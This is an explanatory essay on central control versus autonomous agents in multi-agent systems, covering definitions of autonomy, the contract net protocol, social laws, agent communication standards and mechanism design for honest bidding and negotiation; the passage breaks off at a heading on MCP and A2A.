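# Central control and self-determined agents: two models of coordination in multi-agent systems

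## What makes an agent autonomous, and what does coordination require?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and affect one another. In computer science, an agent is a bounded system that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of some goal. Warehouse robots, programs that bid in online auctions, assistants that run on large language models, people and animals can all count as agents. Researchers have studied such groups since the 1980s and describe their coordination in two broad ways. In one, a single designer, a controller or a set of shared rules fixes how the agents behave together. In the other, each agent determines its own behaviour, so one agent has to offer cooperation and another has to accept it. Which description fits a given system depends on what "control" and "autonomous" mean, and researchers use both words in several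 senses.

### Couriers at a depot

In a hypothetical depot, a dozen couriers share a single loading bay, so two vans cannot load at once. Nobody can load a parcel before the night shift has sorted it. Delivering a piano requires two couriers at the same door at the same time. An order for a wardrobe in three boxes is complete only when all three have arrived, possibly in different vans.

In each case, what one person does changes what another can usefully do. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as managing such dependencies among activities. In the working-paper version of their survey (1993), they analyse shared resources (the bay), producer-consumer relations (the sorting), simultaneity constraints (the piano) and dependencies between a task and its subtasks (the wardrobe).

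Under this definition, coordination among couriers who share a loading bay requires only that someone's choice takes the other couriers into account at some point. The choice may be made by a dispatcher this morning, by a manager who drew up a loading rota last month, or by the couriers themselves when they meet at the bay. The definition doesn't require a dispatcher or a common goal, since couriers from two rival firms who share the bay still have a dependency to manage.

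### Three questions about control

The question of who controls the depot is therefore at least three questions: who sets the couriers' goals, who chooses their actions as they work, and who sets the rules for how they deal with one another, such as the rule that the first van in the queue loads first. The answer can differ from one question to the next, as four systems show.

| System | Who sets the goals? | Who chooses actions while the system runs? | Who fixes the rules of interaction? |
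|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fleet driven remotely from one control room | The operating company | The control room | The operating company |
| Team of programs built by one firm | The firm | Each program | The firm |
| Auction among rival firms' agents | Each firm, for its own agent | Each agent | The auction house |
| Flock of wild birds | No outside party | Each bird | Nobody; the pattern arises from how birds respond to their neighbours |

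Only the robot fleet is under central control, meaning that while the system runs, one component decides what the others do. The firm's team of programs has no such component, but it has a central design, because one party wrote every agent's goals or decision rules beforehand. Researchers in distributed problem solving, a branch of early distributed AI, built teams of this sort. The auction has neither central control nor a central design. Its participants share a protocol, which sets what a bid commits the bidder to and leaves the amount to each agent.

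A computer simulation of a flock belongs in the second row of the table because a programmer wrote the rule that every simulated bird follows, even though no bird leads. The simulation may look the same on a screen as a real flock, so an observer who sees only the movement cannot tell whether anyone designed it.

Who chooses an agent's actions can also depend on the level of detail considered. *MALBO* (2025) cites a research system as a practical case of centralised control. In that system, a lead agent, or orchestrator, plans while sub-agents gather information in parallel. The orchestrator decides what each sub-agent works on, but a sub-agent that picks its own searches still makes some choices. Whether that makes it autonomous depends on the definition.

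### Four definitions of autonomy

In the most widely used definition, from *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) call a system autonomous if it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. Autonomy is one of four properties in their weak notion of agency. The others are social ability (the agent communicates with other agents), reactivity (it responds in time to changes around it) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards a goal). The notion is deliberately broad, so even an ordinary background process on a computer could qualify if it had these properties. Their criterion for autonomy covers who acts while the system runs, but not where its goals came from.

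*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) turns the same idea into a scale, defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. The "user" may be another AI agent.

Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, sharpened the criterion by contrasting agents with objects. In object-oriented programming, an object bundles data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. Any other object can call a public method at any time, and the method then runs, so Jennings describes objects as "totally obedient to one another". An agent instead receives a request and decides whether to act on it. A parcel locker that opens for anyone who enters the code behaves like an object. A courier behaves like an agent when a colleague asks them to take three more parcels, because they can consider the space in the van and their afternoon schedule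 and refuse. Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) summarize the contrast by calling agents "objects with attitude".

Jennings is concerned with where the design places the choice of action, since a programmer can also write an ordinary method that checks a condition and declines to run. He gives engineering reasons for placing the choice inside the agent. The agent can choose based on its actual situation, while a caller would have to rely on an outside view of it. In a complex system, the designer also cannot foresee every interaction, so the components must be able to make and answer requests that nobody planned for. The drawback is that a request no longer guarantees a result.

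The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation rather than a property that a system simply has: an agent is autonomous from something or someone. In a later commentary, *Autonomy for AGI* (2012), he added that autonomy always concerns some particular matter. An agent may plan free of another's influence yet lack permission to act. A courier can be autonomous from the dispatcher in choosing the route but not in choosing which parcels to carry, and can depend on a colleague for the van keys.

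Within this scheme, Castelfranchi distinguishes two degrees of autonomy from other agents. An agent with executive autonomy chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set. An agent with motivational autonomy has its own goals and adopts another agent's goal only for its own reasons. To protect motivational autonomy, the 1995 paper proposes a "double filter" against influence, one for beliefs and one for goals. Others cannot change an agent's beliefs by promises or threats. If a colleague offers a courier twenty pounds to believe that the ring road is open, the courier may drive that way, but the offer is not evidence that the road is open. Others also cannot change the agent's goals directly and must instead give it a reason to adopt a new one.

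Such an agent is not necessarily selfish. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) describes adoption as coming to have a goal because one believes that another agent has it, and keeping it only as long as the other does. A courier carrying a parcel as a favour to a colleague drops the errand on learning that the colleague no longer wants it delivered. An agent may adopt a goal out of altruism, for an expected return (as in trade), or because both parties share a goal that neither can reach alone.

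Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno made the demand for goals of one's own into a formal test. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, write their definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory, and arrange everything in three nested classes:

- An object is anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An agent is an object together with a non-empty set of goals, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
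- An autonomous agent is an agent together with a non-empty set of motivations, meaning desires or preferences that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

Luck and d'Inverno define "agent" much more broadly than usual. A coffee cup on a table is an object, but it becomes an agent when somebody pours coffee into it, because it then serves that person's goal of storing coffee. It can later revert to being an object. Ordinary computer programs are also agents, because they serve goals their programmers gave them. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno include agents that generate their own goals from motivations. Their example of a motivation is greed, which doesn't describe a state of the world but can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

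Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It has three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it generates goals of attaching tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace its current goal with recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno count the robot as autonomous because it generates these goals itself, in response to its environment, and nobody imposes them. They also treat autonomy as absolute, so a system either has it or lacks it, whatever the context. Castelfranchi disagrees with them on this, though he shares their view that motivation is important.

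The line between autonomous and non-autonomous agents is arguably less sharp than the formalism suggests. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, represents a motivation by its kind, its numerical strength and whether that strength is fixed, and suggests that the strongest motivation might take control. A household vacuum cleaner that weighs dirt against battery level could fit that description. The paper briefly acknowledges that goal generation might come in degrees, but sets that possibility aside.

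### One agent, different verdicts

Suppose the depot's manager gives a written instruction to a language-model agent, in which a large language model makes the decisions and has access to tools. The agent's only instruction is to deliver today's parcels by six and use as little fuel as possible. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), such an agent usually receives its goal as text, divides it into subtasks, makes a plan and acts. Say that this one directs a delivery robot all day without anyone intervening. It changes the route when a road closes and turns down another agent's request for help because the detour would use too much fuel.

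The agent is autonomous by Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, since it acts without direct intervention and controls its own state. It also passes Jennings's test, because it can refuse. In Castelfranchi's terms, it has executive autonomy from the manager but no motivational autonomy. For Luck and d'Inverno, it is an agent but not an autonomous one, because it took its goal from the manager and has nothing from which to generate another once the last parcel is gone. Its subtasks do not make it autonomous either, because it derived all of them from that goal.

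La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many groups of language models described as "multi-agent" lack autonomy altogether. Prompts script their roles, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow passes one model's output to the next. A model that runs when called and returns text to the caller is closer to what Jennings calls an object than to what he calls an agent. Wooldridge and Luck, who take different sides in the dispute over definitions, both co-wrote the paper. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that the autonomy of current systems is "largely behavioral rather than reasoned". The systems act on their own but lack explicit goals and commitments that an outsider could inspect.

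Researchers still use the competing criteria, sometimes within one study. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats freedom from outside control and the ability to generate one's own goals as parts of a single capacity, and cites Luck's work for the ability to generate goals. By the older definitions, the delivery agent would be free from outside control but unable to generate its own goals.

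### The designer behind the motives

An obvious objection is that somebody built the tyre-fitting robot and chose its "hunger". The roboticist Luc Steels made a version of this objection in 1995. According to *Autonomy*, a short position paper by Luck and d'Inverno, Steels required an autonomous system to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By that standard, most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they are not independent of their designers' control.

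Wooldridge and Jennings need not answer the objection, because their criterion concerns intervention while the agent is operating, not its earlier design. Jennings explicitly accepts the designer's role by defining an agent as acting "in order to meet its design objectives". Both replies are sound, but only because neither definition requires an agent to have goals of its own.

Luck and d'Inverno accept that a designer can choose motivations that constrain and guide what an agent does. They argue that control is then "on-board", because the designer's influence works through the agent's own machinery and nobody steers it from outside. This is a real difference from remote control, but the designer still influences the agent by choosing its motivations beforehand.

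Castelfranchi's relational view handles the case best because it lets us ask "autonomous from whom?" The robot may be autonomous from the factory's other machines and from its operator, but not from the firm that wrote its motives. His 2011 list of where goals come from includes both engineered and evolved motives, and people do not usually consider themselves less autonomous because their hunger evolved. The parallel is imperfect because a firm, unlike evolution, has interests and can often update the robot's motives.

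*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) focuses on that last power and drops the origin of goals from the definition of autonomy. For Ferreira, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation that fixes what it may do on the holder's behalf. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous on this account, even if its objective came from outside. The tyre-fitting robot is not autonomous if the factory holds such a mandate, however many goals the robot generates. Ferreira treats ownership as separate from a mandate, so an autonomous agent still has an owner who can switch it off.

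We can't determine how a group coordinates by applying these definitions to each agent separately. Suppose one firm builds twelve delivery robots for the depot, gives each of them motivations of the tyre-fitting kind and employs no dispatcher. Luck and d'Inverno would count twelve autonomous agents, but the firm designed the whole group and can read every decision rule before the robots start work. If twelve rival firms had each built one robot to the same plan, the robots could be identical inside, but no single party would have set all their goals or be able to rewrite the whole group.

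## Did classical multi-agent systems assume central control?

Early researchers in distributed AI, the part of AI that deals with interacting agents, divided their field largely by whether one party designed the whole group. Distributed problem solving covered groups built for one common task. Researchers in a newer branch studied agents with separate interests and called their work "multi-agent systems", a name that later spread to the whole field.

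Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, distinguished distributed problem solving from multi-agent systems in the narrow sense by whether a single body can directly influence the preferences of all the agents at design time. Researchers in distributed problem solving assume that one can. Those in multi-agent systems assume that no such body exists, so each agent serves its own designer and the group has no shared measure of success. The paper's example is two computers, owned by the rival telephone companies AT&T and MCI, that negotiate over sharing message traffic.

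The criterion determines how a researcher can get agents to adopt a behaviour that helps the whole system. In distributed problem solving, the researcher can build the behaviour into every agent, whereas in the other branch the researcher can only arrange the environment so that selfish agents choose it for themselves.

Behaviour alone doesn't show which kind of system is running, as with real and simulated flocks. One designer might make agents compete because competition speeds up the work, and selfish agents might help one another because each benefits. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore treat the split mainly as one between research agendas. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) illustrates this with two methods agents use to build a joint plan from local pieces. The researchers behind one tested it against lost messages and failed agents,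 while those behind the other asked how it would cope with agents that lie.

The criterion concerns who designed the agents. It does not settle whether any component gives them orders while they are running, so testing the common claim that classical systems assumed central control requires looking at how those systems worked.

### How the contract net hands out work

The contract net is a good place to check, because it is one of the best-known systems in distributed problem solving and its agents all served one task. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of processors that solve a problem together, such as mapping vehicle traffic over a large area from scattered sensors. Each processor acts as an agent. An agent with a task to hand out is the manager of that task, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. A task passes through these steps:

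1. The manager announces the task. The message contains a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information that a bid must include and a deadline.
2. Agents that meet the conditions rank the announcement against others they have received. An idle agent can then bid on the task it prefers, or wait for a better one.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to one or more bidders. It can award the task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or turn down every bid and announce the task again.
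4. The contractor does the work and reports the result, with interim reports if the manager wants them. The manager can also end the contract early.
5. If the task is too large, the contractor splits it and announces the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

Both sides choose, each at its own step, and they can use different criteria. In Smith's traffic-mapping example, managers chose a variety of sensors spread across their area, while the sensor agents chose the nearest manager because communication would be easier.

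Smith describes such a network as having "neither global control nor global data storage". In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, Davis and Smith (1981) reject a central controller because requests for decisions would eventually arrive faster than it could answer them, and its failure would stop the whole system.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein nevertheless list the contract net under "centrally directed" execution, and some of its details support that label. Bids are binding, so an agent that has bid can't refuse the award. A manager that ends a contract also ends all the subcontracts below it. But a manager directs only the work it has handed out, and its contractor may be managing other tasks at the same time. No agent decides what all the others do, so the contract net lacks central control in the sense used here. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also list it among economic approaches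 later in the same article, which suggests that they didn't think the first label fully described it.

### What local choices cost

Suppose two couriers at the depot, X and Y, use the protocol to share out two jobs. Each can take only one job and bids what the job would cost.

| Courier | Cost of job A | Cost of job B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 12 |

The manager of job A announces first. X bids 4, Y bids 5, and X wins. By the time the manager of job B announces, X is busy, so Y wins B with a bid of 12. The winning bids total 16. A planner who could see the whole table would give A to Y and B to X, for a total of 11.

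Each manager took the cheapest bid on offer. But X is only 1 cheaper than Y on job A and 6 cheaper on job B, and the manager of job A has no way of knowing that. If the manager of job B had announced first, X would have taken B for 6 and Y would have taken A for 5, which is the planner's solution. The loss also has no fixed limit. If job B cost Y 100, local awards would total 104, while the planner's total would still be 11.

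Davis and Smith recognised the problem and gave a similar example, in which two managers choose at the same time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first manager rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while the second rates X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. Both want X, although the group would do better if the first manager settled for Y. To discover this, the managers would have to exchange extensive information before every award, which would bring back the delays that distributed control was meant to avoid. Davis and Smith report that poor matches didn't seriously reduce overall performance in their experiments, but they had run only a few, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

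In the example, the planner does better partly because it already knows about job B when it assigns job A. If job B had not yet come in, a planner at the depot would also have given A to X. Davis and Smith had this situation in mind, since their sensor networks had to handle signals that arrived unpredictably.

In return for the occasional bad match, the group gets a system that is hard to stop and easy to extend. If X's van breaks down, the manager of X's job can detect the failure and announce the job again. A third courier can join by listening for announcements and bidding. Nobody has to keep a central list of couriers or collect all their costs. When most agents are busy and announcements go unanswered, an idle agent can instead advertise that it is free, and a manager can award it a suitable task directly.

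### Who wrote the bidding rules?

No agent commands the others in a contract net, but people decide beforehand how the agents will choose. In Smith's design, the system's user supplies the procedures for ranking announcements and bids. Davis and Smith state explicitly that the agents have a common purpose, since the system has a single task and its builders choose the hardware and software with that task in mind. They describe the agents as "perfectly willing to accommodate one another".

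The protocol relies on this willingness. As Durfee and Rosenschein point out, an agent in the contract net does tasks for others without needing a reason to. It bids honestly and receives no payment. A courier who didn't want job B could avoid it by overstating its cost, and Smith's protocol has no rule that gives the courier an incentive to be honest.

A factory version shows how much the designer can settle in advance. Shaw and Whinston (1987), in *A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation*, applied the contract net to manufacturing cells, which are groups of machines that each have their own host computer. In their example, a cell bids the total time it would need for a task, and the lowest bid wins. When three cells bid 9, 8 and 4 for the last task of a job, the third cell gets it. Shaw and Whinston note that these awards reproduce a standard scheduling rule in which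 the task with the shortest processing time goes first. They add that counting travel and waiting time as well generally works better. The factory's owner could switch to that rule by changing the bidding formula in every cell. The cells would still negotiate each job without a dispatcher, but one party would have chosen the scheduling policy for all of them.

This is central design without central control. It is also the part of the common claim that holds for the contract net.

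### Why researchers assumed a common goal

Researchers in distributed problem solving had good reason to give their agents a common goal. *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, 1989) describes sensor networks in which each station picks up only some of the signals. Sending all the raw data to one site would take a lot of communication and make the network depend on that site, so it is better for each station to interpret its own data and send a few conclusions to the others. If the network has one owner who wants one map, the stations have no competing interests to represent.

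Coordination was difficult even among cooperative agents. *Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, McArthur and colleagues, 1984) describes two aircraft on a possible collision course. One has to detour, but if both do, they may create a new conflict. The aircraft share a goal but still need a way to decide which one will detour. By assuming a common goal, researchers could study this problem without also asking whether an agent would lie or refuse.

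In factories, it was natural to assume a common goal because one firm usually owned all the machines. According to *Part flow orchestration in distributed manufacturing processing*, a thesis from Purdue University, all the standard approaches to moving workpieces through a factory relied on central control, openly or implicitly. Researchers who brought negotiation into factories were therefore moving away from central control. *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net* (Parunak, 1987) describes one such project, a factory control system that divided up tasks through a protocol like Smith's. In *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (1981), Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared six ways of distributing control among processors. They expected distributed processing to be faster, cheaper, more reliable and more flexible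 than central processing.

Critics called shared goals contrived because truly autonomous agents would have to arrive at cooperation out of self-interest. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, reports the reply that the agents are artificial, so their builders can give them common goals. This works for a sensor network with one owner, but not for the computers of AT&T and MCI, because neither company can set the goals of the other's computers. Durfee also warns that a shared goal can hide disagreement. Specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing may all want to make a good, profitable car and still disagree about how to build it.

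### Agents that need a reason to help

In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), Rosenschein and Genesereth observed that virtually all researchers in distributed AI gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals. Such agents share information and carry out whatever tasks others ask of them. Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and objected that it excluded most of the ways intelligent agents can interact. For example, an automated secretary arranging a meeting with another secretary has to look after its own employer's diary.

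Their alternative uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each agent picks an action and, at the same time, lists the joint outcomes it would accept. An outcome on every agent's list becomes a deal. If several outcomes are on every list, a fair arbiter picks one, and the agents must then carry out their parts. If no outcome is on every list, each agent takes the action it originally picked. Nobody sets the agents' goals in this model, but the agents depend on something outside them to make promises binding.

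Suppose that the two couriers work for rival firms and that the local awards have left X with job A and Y with job B. Swapping jobs would save 5 overall, but X's cost would rise from 4 to 6 while Y's fell from 12 to 5. A benevolent X would agree to the swap, but an X that cares only about its own firm's costs has no reason to put it on its list. If payments were possible, X's firm would want at least 2 and Y's firm would gain by paying anything below 7, so both could benefit even though their interests conflict over the price.

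Sandholm (1993) added prices of this kind to the contract net, for dispatch centres that belong to different haulage operations. A centre announces a delivery and the most it will pay, which is what it expects to save by not making the delivery itself. Another centre bids if it can fit the delivery into its routes for less. In the main experiment, the price was halfway between the announced maximum and the bidder's added cost, so both centres gained equally. With the same split, Y's firm would pay 4.5 for the couriers' swap, and each firm would be 2.5 better off.

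Sandholm tested the system on a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five centres in Finland, three belonging to one company and two to another. Trading deliveries reduced transport costs considerably, though some contracts lost money because bids were binding and a centre's routes could change between its bid and the award. The experiment shows that Smith's sequence of announcement, bid and award can work without a common goal. It doesn't show how software from rival designers would behave, since both companies' agents came from Sandholm's system and used similar route planners.

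d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *Understanding Autonomous Interaction*, rejected benevolence on principle. Since autonomous agents in their sense act on their own motivations, they concluded that the idea of agents helping whenever possible "has no place" in modelling them. An agent that makes a request has to predict how the other agent will respond and then observe what happens.

D'Inverno and Luck's argument rules out automatic obedience but allows central design. They count even a goal that looks altruistic as serving a "selfish" motivation. A firm could therefore give all its robots a strong motive to help one another, and the robots would behave much like benevolent agents.

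### Central design was more common than central control

Some classical systems used central control. Durfee's survey includes methods in which a single agent collects the plans of all the others and synchronises them so that the agents don't undo one another's work. But this was one technique among several, and both the contract net and the sensor networks were designed to avoid depending on a single controller. Much of the early work did assume, however, that a designer could give every agent the same purpose.

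From 1985 on, a large part of the tradition gave up that assumption as well. Even researchers who worked on cooperation did not always keep to it. In 1989, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill included in their list of applications a negotiation between two corporations' expert systems over the price and delivery date of a major purchase. The corporations would share an interest in reaching an agreement, but neither would have designed the other's system.

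## What do shared protocols guarantee?

Two corporations whose systems negotiate a purchase need shared rules, for instance about what counts as an offer and whether it binds the side that made it. A shared protocol supplies such rules. It can forbid certain actions, define what messages mean, or arrange payments so that agents do not profit from lying. Its guarantees depend on which of these it does and on what the agents accept before they start. The protocols that language-model agents now use mostly standardise how one program sends a request to another and tracks its progress.

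### Traffic laws for robots

Robots that share a building can get in one another's way even if each of them navigates perfectly. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) rejects two extreme remedies. The first is for a single programmer to write the code for every robot, but a project at Stanford University planned to fill one building with about a hundred robots that members of the department would program individually. The second is for the robots to resolve each conflict as it arises, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. With many robots, the controller could become the bottleneck that Davis and Smith had warned of, and negotiation might be necessary at every step.

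Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. The law rules out plans that use the left side, but it lets each programmer rely on the other robots to keep right.

How much freedom a law has to remove depends partly on what the robots can sense. Shoham and Tennenholtz analyzed this on a square grid where two robots on the same square count as a collision. If the robots can't detect one another, a law can prevent collisions by making them all move without stopping along one fixed route through every square. But a robot whose target is the square just behind it then has to go all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100-by-100 grid.

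A much looser law works if each robot can detect others one square away. Robots travel on a network of one-way roads laid over the grid, and the first to arrive at a junction has priority. Further rules cover the blocks between the roads. On a large grid with fairly few robots, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3n steps. Programmers can still choose which places their robots visit and in what order.

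Finding a suitable law is hard in general. Shoham and Tennenholtz represent a law as a list of actions, each with the conditions under which the law forbids it. They pick out a set of states that agents may need to reach, and call a law "useful" if an agent in any of these states has a legal plan that is certain to take it to any other state in the set, whatever the other agents legally do. Other agents can block the plan if the law prohibits too little, and the agent may have no legal plan if it prohibits too much.

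They proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. The proof translates a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a law. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. In the translation, an agent gets past a clause by taking an action that stands for one of the clause's terms, and the action works only if the law forbids the action for the opposite term. A law that lets the agent past every clause therefore solves the logic problem.

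This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start. A designer can also find a useful law in polynomial time if an agent's state breaks down into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

These guarantees all assume that every robot obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a disobedient one could do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein objected that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else keeps. This objection applies more to some laws than to others. A robot gains nothing by driving on the left while the rest keep right, because it would run into them. But a courier who jumps the queue for the depot's loading bay leaves earlier, as long as the other couriers wait their turn. The queue rule therefore needs either couriers who will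 obey it even when they could gain by breaking it, or some sanction for those who don't.

### Who can check what a message means?

Social laws reduce the need for agents to communicate, but rival firms that want to trade jobs still have to exchange offers. Around 1990, a research effort funded by the US Department of Defense began developing the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). A KQML message carries a label for what the sender is doing, such as telling or asking. When a sender tells a fact, it is reporting that the fact is in its own store of knowledge. Projects interpreted the labels differently, and the language split into dialects.

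The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an international organisation of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with formal definitions. Its standard, FIPA (2002), defines 22 kinds of message, among them "inform", "request", "propose", "agree" and "refuse". Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only under this condition:

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

The first part means that i believes φ. The second means that i doesn't think j already has a view, certain or uncertain, about whether φ is true. Agent i sends the message to get j to believe φ. Many other messages are special cases of "inform". For example, an agent agrees to a request by informing the other agent that it intends to carry out the action once some condition holds.

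The receiver keeps its autonomy under these definitions. In the FIPA standard, an agent may ignore a request, and whether it believes a message depends on how much it trusts the sender. The sender, however, must be sincere. A footnote excludes from the standard's scope cases where an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information. Such cases are likely to be common between rival firms.

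Suppose courier Y informs courier X that the ring road is open. If Y doesn't believe this, Y has violated the standard, but X sees only the message. The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised this as a general objection to defining messages by mental states. When different parties build the agents, an outsider has no uniform way to determine what each one believes or intends, and so can't establish whether it complies with the standard. Reading the code may not help, since many programs have no component that anyone could identify as their beliefs.

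Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create, and expressed those commitments in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what is true at different times. Suppose Y offers to deliver a wardrobe by six for a fee of 12 if X accepts by noon. The offer commits Y conditionally, and X's acceptance makes the commitment unconditional. Anyone with a record of the messages and the delivery can tell whether Y kept the commitment, without knowing what Y intended.

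The approach can also cover statements of fact, if telling X that the road is open commits Y to its being open. A courier who was honestly mistaken would then have broken a commitment just as a liar would. Anyone deciding whom to trust would lose that distinction, but this is arguably acceptable in exchange for a rule that outsiders can check. Besides sharing a vocabulary, the agents must agree on which messages bind them, when they may withdraw, and whose record of events counts.

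Public commitments only make a broken agreement visible. They give an agent no reason to reveal private information, such as its true cost of making a delivery.

### An auction in which honest bids are best

Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, deals with private information of this kind. Designers choose the rules of an interaction so that agents who pursue their own interests produce the result the designers want. A standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

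Suppose the depot auctions a loading slot among three rival firms. The slot is worth 10 to firm A, 7 to firm B and 4 to firm C, and each firm knows only its own figure. If each bids its true value, A wins, pays B's bid of 7 and gains 3.

None of them can do better by bidding differently. If A bids 8, it still wins and still pays 7. If it bids 6, it loses the slot to B and gains nothing. B could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for a slot it values at 7 and lose 3. C would lose 6 by doing the same.

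A firm does best to bid its true value because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Let v be the value of the slot to the firm and p the highest bid among its rivals. Winning gains the firm v − p, so it wants to win when v is greater than p and lose when v is smaller. A bid of exactly v does both, whatever p is. If winners paid their own bids instead, A would want to bid just above 7, and it would have to guess what B would bid.

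The same auction can be run in reverse, with the lowest bidder getting the job and being paid the second-lowest bid. This would remove the incentive to misstate costs that remains in the contract net, at least when there is only one job to award.

The rule depends on the winner paying and on the bidders trusting the auctioneer, who could invent a bid of 9 and raise A's price from 7 to 9. The auction also does not prevent collusion. If B agrees to bid zero, A pays only 4, and the two firms can share the 3 that A saves.

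### When can an agent gain by lying?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein applied this way of thinking to agents that bargain over who does which tasks. They imagined representatives of several companies choosing a protocol for their agents by comparing the proven properties of each candidate. Since nobody can dictate how a company builds its agent, the protocol should come with a strategy that no company would want to change later. If that strategy is to tell the truth, game theorists call the protocol incentive compatible.

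The main example has two agents delivering letters. Both start and finish at the post office and can carry any number of letters, and each aims only to travel as short a distance as possible. Before setting out, the agents declare their letters and divide them up. They choose the division that maximises the product of the distances they each save, a solution the mathematician John Nash derived from conditions for a fair bargain.

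Suppose two agents both have letters for the same two houses, one 1 kilometre from the post office and the other 2 kilometres away in a different direction. Working alone, each would travel 6 kilometres in round trips. If both are honest, chance decides who takes which house, and each saves 3 kilometres on average. If one agent hides its letter for the near house, it appears to have only a 4-kilometre trip to make. Sending it to the far house would seem to save it nothing, so the protocol sends it to the near house, where it also delivers the hidden letter and so saves 4 kilometres.

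What Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an all-or-nothing deal removes the advantage of hiding a letter. A lottery gives every declared letter to one agent, with odds that split the expected saving equally. Two honest agents still save 3 kilometres each on average. An agent that hides a letter has to deliver it itself whenever the lottery gives the round to the other agent, and in this example its expected saving falls to about 2.7 kilometres.

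Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that when two agents negotiate all-or-nothing deals, no lie or combination of lies benefits the agent telling it if costs are concave. Concave means that adding tasks to a list never raises the cost by more than adding the same tasks to a shorter list contained in it. Queries to a shared database satisfy this condition, and so does letter delivery if the road network has no loops. If the network has loops, letter delivery can violate the condition.

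When it fails, an agent may gain by inventing a letter. In one of their examples, the first agent's letters require a round of 6 kilometres and the second agent's a round of 4, while a single round with all the letters takes 7 (units added). The first agent then claims to have another letter, for an address it could visit without lengthening its own round, but the combined round now appears to take 9.

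| | Both honest | First agent adds a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent length of the combined round | 7 | 9 |
| Apparent saving for each agent | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the first agent does the round | 9/14 (64%) | 11/18 (61%) |
| First agent's real expected saving | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Second agent's real expected saving | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first agent now does the combined round slightly less often. When it does, it leaves out the invented letter and travels only 7 kilometres. The second agent travels the full 9 kilometres when its turn comes, so the lie also adds needless travel, and the real joint saving falls from 3 kilometres to 2.22.

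The invented letter has to be a decoy, one that the agent can produce on demand, because the second agent may have to carry it. If the agent can't produce the letter, the lie may be discovered when the agents exchange letters, and a heavy enough penalty can deter it. Decoys are harder to deter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that under all-or-nothing deals, an agent that knows its own round is the longer one can construct a decoy that may help it and never harms it. The agent doesn't need to know where the other agent's letters are going.

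The same bargaining rules can thus reward either honesty or lying, depending on the town's road map. The proofs also assume that something outside the negotiation enforces the agents' agreements.

Preventing lies can make agreements less efficient. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, considered encounters in which one agent's actions can obstruct another's, as when two cars approach an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other car's lane where it is going, but not how much getting there matters to its driver. The paper compared two ways of using what agents declare about how much their goals matter to them. The stricter one was more stable, meaning that agents had less reason to depart from the recommended strategy, but the more tolerant one produced more efficient agreements.

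### What MCP and A2A standardise

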